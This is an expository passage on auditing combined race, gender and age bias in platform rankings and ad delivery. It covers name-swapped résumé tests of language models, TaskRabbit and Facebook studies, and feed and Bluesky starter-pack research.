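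Mic's *Data shows race and sex bias is costly for gig economy workers* reports that white men on TaskRabbit appeared at position 6.5 of 15 on average and Black men at 7.4. With the usual logarithmic weights, moving from 6.5 to 7.4 would reduce a worker's exposure by about 5%. Among women, however, Black and Asian workers ranked higher than white workers. An audit that compared all Black workers with all white workers would have averaged these two opposite gaps. The general statement that TaskRabbit ranked Black workers lower is therefore a poor guide to Black women's rankings. If the reversal is not due to chance, it is an interaction in the opposite direction from double disadvantage.

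Reviews make the cause hard to identify. White women on TaskRabbit received 10% fewer reviews than white men, and Asian men 13% fewer. The researchers suspected that the ranking used this feedback. If it did, reviews raise the same problem as a platform's own relevance scores, and the auditor should report the ranking gap both with and without adjusting for reviews. Fiverr makes the cause even harder to identify, because the researchers found bias in its reviews too but not the same effect on its search results.

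Unlike laboratory tests, observational audits like these cover what real recruiters and customers see. Their weakness is that the people in the lists differ in many ways besides race and gender. Neither study examines a social feed, but recruiter search draws on a social network, and the searcher's connections affect who appears.

### Changing only the name on a résumé

An auditor who can feed inputs into a ranking system can submit the same résumé under different names and compare the results. Because the résumés are otherwise identical, the name must have caused any systematic difference.

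In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested whether three language models used for document search rank résumés differently depending on the race and gender associated with the applicant's name. Each model converts a job description and a set of résumés into lists of numbers, then ranks the résumés by how similar their numbers are to those of the job. The researchers used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions from nine occupations, with names associated with white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They tested for significant differences in each model and occupation. White names had the advantage in 85.1% of these tests, and women's names in only 11.1%.

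Black men came last, although those two results would lead an auditor to expect Black women to. The models never favored Black men's names over white men's. They favored Black women's names over Black men's in 67% of tests, and Black men's over Black women's in only 15%. The gap between women and men changed direction, as a different gap did on TaskRabbit.

In a larger test published in 2025, Jiafu An and colleagues asked five chatbot models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, each with a randomly assigned identity. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and they gave Black men lower scores. The researchers estimate that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by 1 to 3 percentage points. The two studies had different results for women in general, but Black men fared badly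 in both. An audit of gender alone would have missed this, and so would an intersectional audit that tested only Black women.

Later tests do not all agree. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared thirteen models and found that only GPT-3.5-turbo significantly favoured men, with a positive response rate 1.92 percentage points higher for men than for women. It was also the only model to favour white candidates. Claude 3 Haiku favoured women the most, by 5.80 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no gender gap. Models that favoured women more also tended to favour Black candidates more, which the paper attributes to a shared effect of alignment training.

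But these results cover race and gender separately, so an advantage for Black women could cancel out a penalty for Black men. The newer figures cannot show whether that penalty has disappeared.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combined race and gender, but its task was further from ranking than those in the other studies because the models judged jobs on behalf of candidates. Six models played job-seekers of four racial groups and two genders and rated their interest in job advertisements from 1 to 10. When the wording was subtly exclusionary, Black personas gave the lowest scores, at 6.80 for women and 6.78 for men. Within each racial group, women's and men's scores differed by at most 0.16 points, and a test for interaction between race and gender was not significant (p = 0.21). The paper concludes that gender neither strengthens nor weakens the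 effect of race, which the small differences support more than the p-value does.

*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) tested résumés with and without names to distinguish a penalty for one name from a reward for another. Gemini-fast scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name signalled a Black, Hispanic or white candidate. Claude-fast scored a well-qualified résumé higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, while DeepSeek-fast scored the same résumé higher only with a woman's name. An auditor who compared only the named versions could miss a penalty or reward that applies to everyone.

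The main weakness of all these tests is that they differ from real use. Employers may combine a model with other software and human judgement, which is why the audits under New York's Local Law 144 examine the tools in use. Names also signal attributes other than race and gender, such as class and age, and some names are rarer in the text that models learn from. The résumé studies are only indirect evidence about social platforms. They show that a language model can react to a name, which matters more now that LinkedIn's feed uses such models, but a feed also learns from clicks and follows, which a résumé test does not include.

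### Advertisements with different faces

Outsiders can run controlled experiments on a real social platform by advertising on it. The advertiser chooses the picture, text, budget and eligible audience, and the platform's algorithm selects which of those people see the advertisement. Behzad and colleagues cite earlier audits that found Meta's delivery of job and education advertisements can be biased.

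Levi Kaplan and colleagues used this method in 2022 to study implied identity, meaning the race, gender and age of the person in the picture. They ran Facebook advertisements showing different people and measured the make-up of the audience that Facebook chose. Some advertisements used stock photographs, and others used computer-generated faces, which let the researchers change a person's apparent race, gender or age while keeping the rest of the image much the same.

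Facebook reports the age, gender and location of an ad's viewers but not their race. Auditors therefore use public voter records that include race to target Black voters in one region and white voters in another, which lets them infer each viewer's race from location. They then run a second copy of the ad with the regions swapped. If Black voters make up 60% of viewers in the first copy and 52% in the second, averaging the two to get 56% largely cancels out any difference between the regions.

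Looking at one attribute at a time, Kaplan and colleagues found that Facebook tended to show images to users who shared that attribute with the person pictured. Images of Black people were shown more to Black users, and images of older people to older users. But images of young women went disproportionately to men aged 55 and over. Matching by age or gender would not have predicted this, and an auditor can find it only by analyzing gender and age together, for both the person pictured and the viewers.

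This study is the closest yet to the experiment that LinkedIn's critics need, since real users see the posts and the researchers control the identity. It also removes the effect of the creator's network, because the advertiser pays for distribution instead of relying on followers. That isolates the algorithm but leaves out one of the main sources of unequal visibility for ordinary accounts. The study measured who saw each face, not how many people saw it. A young woman whose posts go mainly to older men may have plenty of impressions and still miss the audience she wants. Advertisers also compete for viewers, so part of any skew may reflect the price of reaching a group.

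### Feeds and creators in 2026

Studies of ordinary feeds have come close to testing combinations of attributes but have not done so. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) compares political content, not demographic groups, but its warnings apply to both. It argues that the choice of unit, such as the post or the account, can alone create or remove an apparent difference in visibility. On the invented platform, minority women could get as many impressions per post as everyone else but fewer per person because they post less. The paper also argues that outsiders who cannot assign treatments should report only bounded, correlational conclusions. Researchers working with Meta have overcome this limit by randomly changing the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The same design could measure how switching to a chronological feed changes the reach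 of each combined group.

Bluesky, a social network with largely open data, lets users publish starter packs, which are lists of accounts that newcomers can follow together. In *Who Belongs Together?*, Adleyba and Varol (2026) studied 2,718 packs with about 145,000 accounts and used software to infer the members' demographics. Pack creators resembled their members in what they posted about, while demographic resemblance varied with the attribute and the topic. The packs matter for visibility. Earlier research that the paper cites found that they accounted for up to 43% of daily follows at their peak, and that accounts gained followers after someone added them to one.

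People choose the packs' members by hand, so an auditor could use the packs to see how much of a combined group's gap arises before any ranking algorithm is involved. The auditor would compare each group's share of pack places with its share of active accounts on the same topic, then count the new followers each place brings. Black women could be missing from the packs, or included but followed less often, and these problems would need different remedies. The demographic labels are inferred, so the auditor would first need a validation sample.
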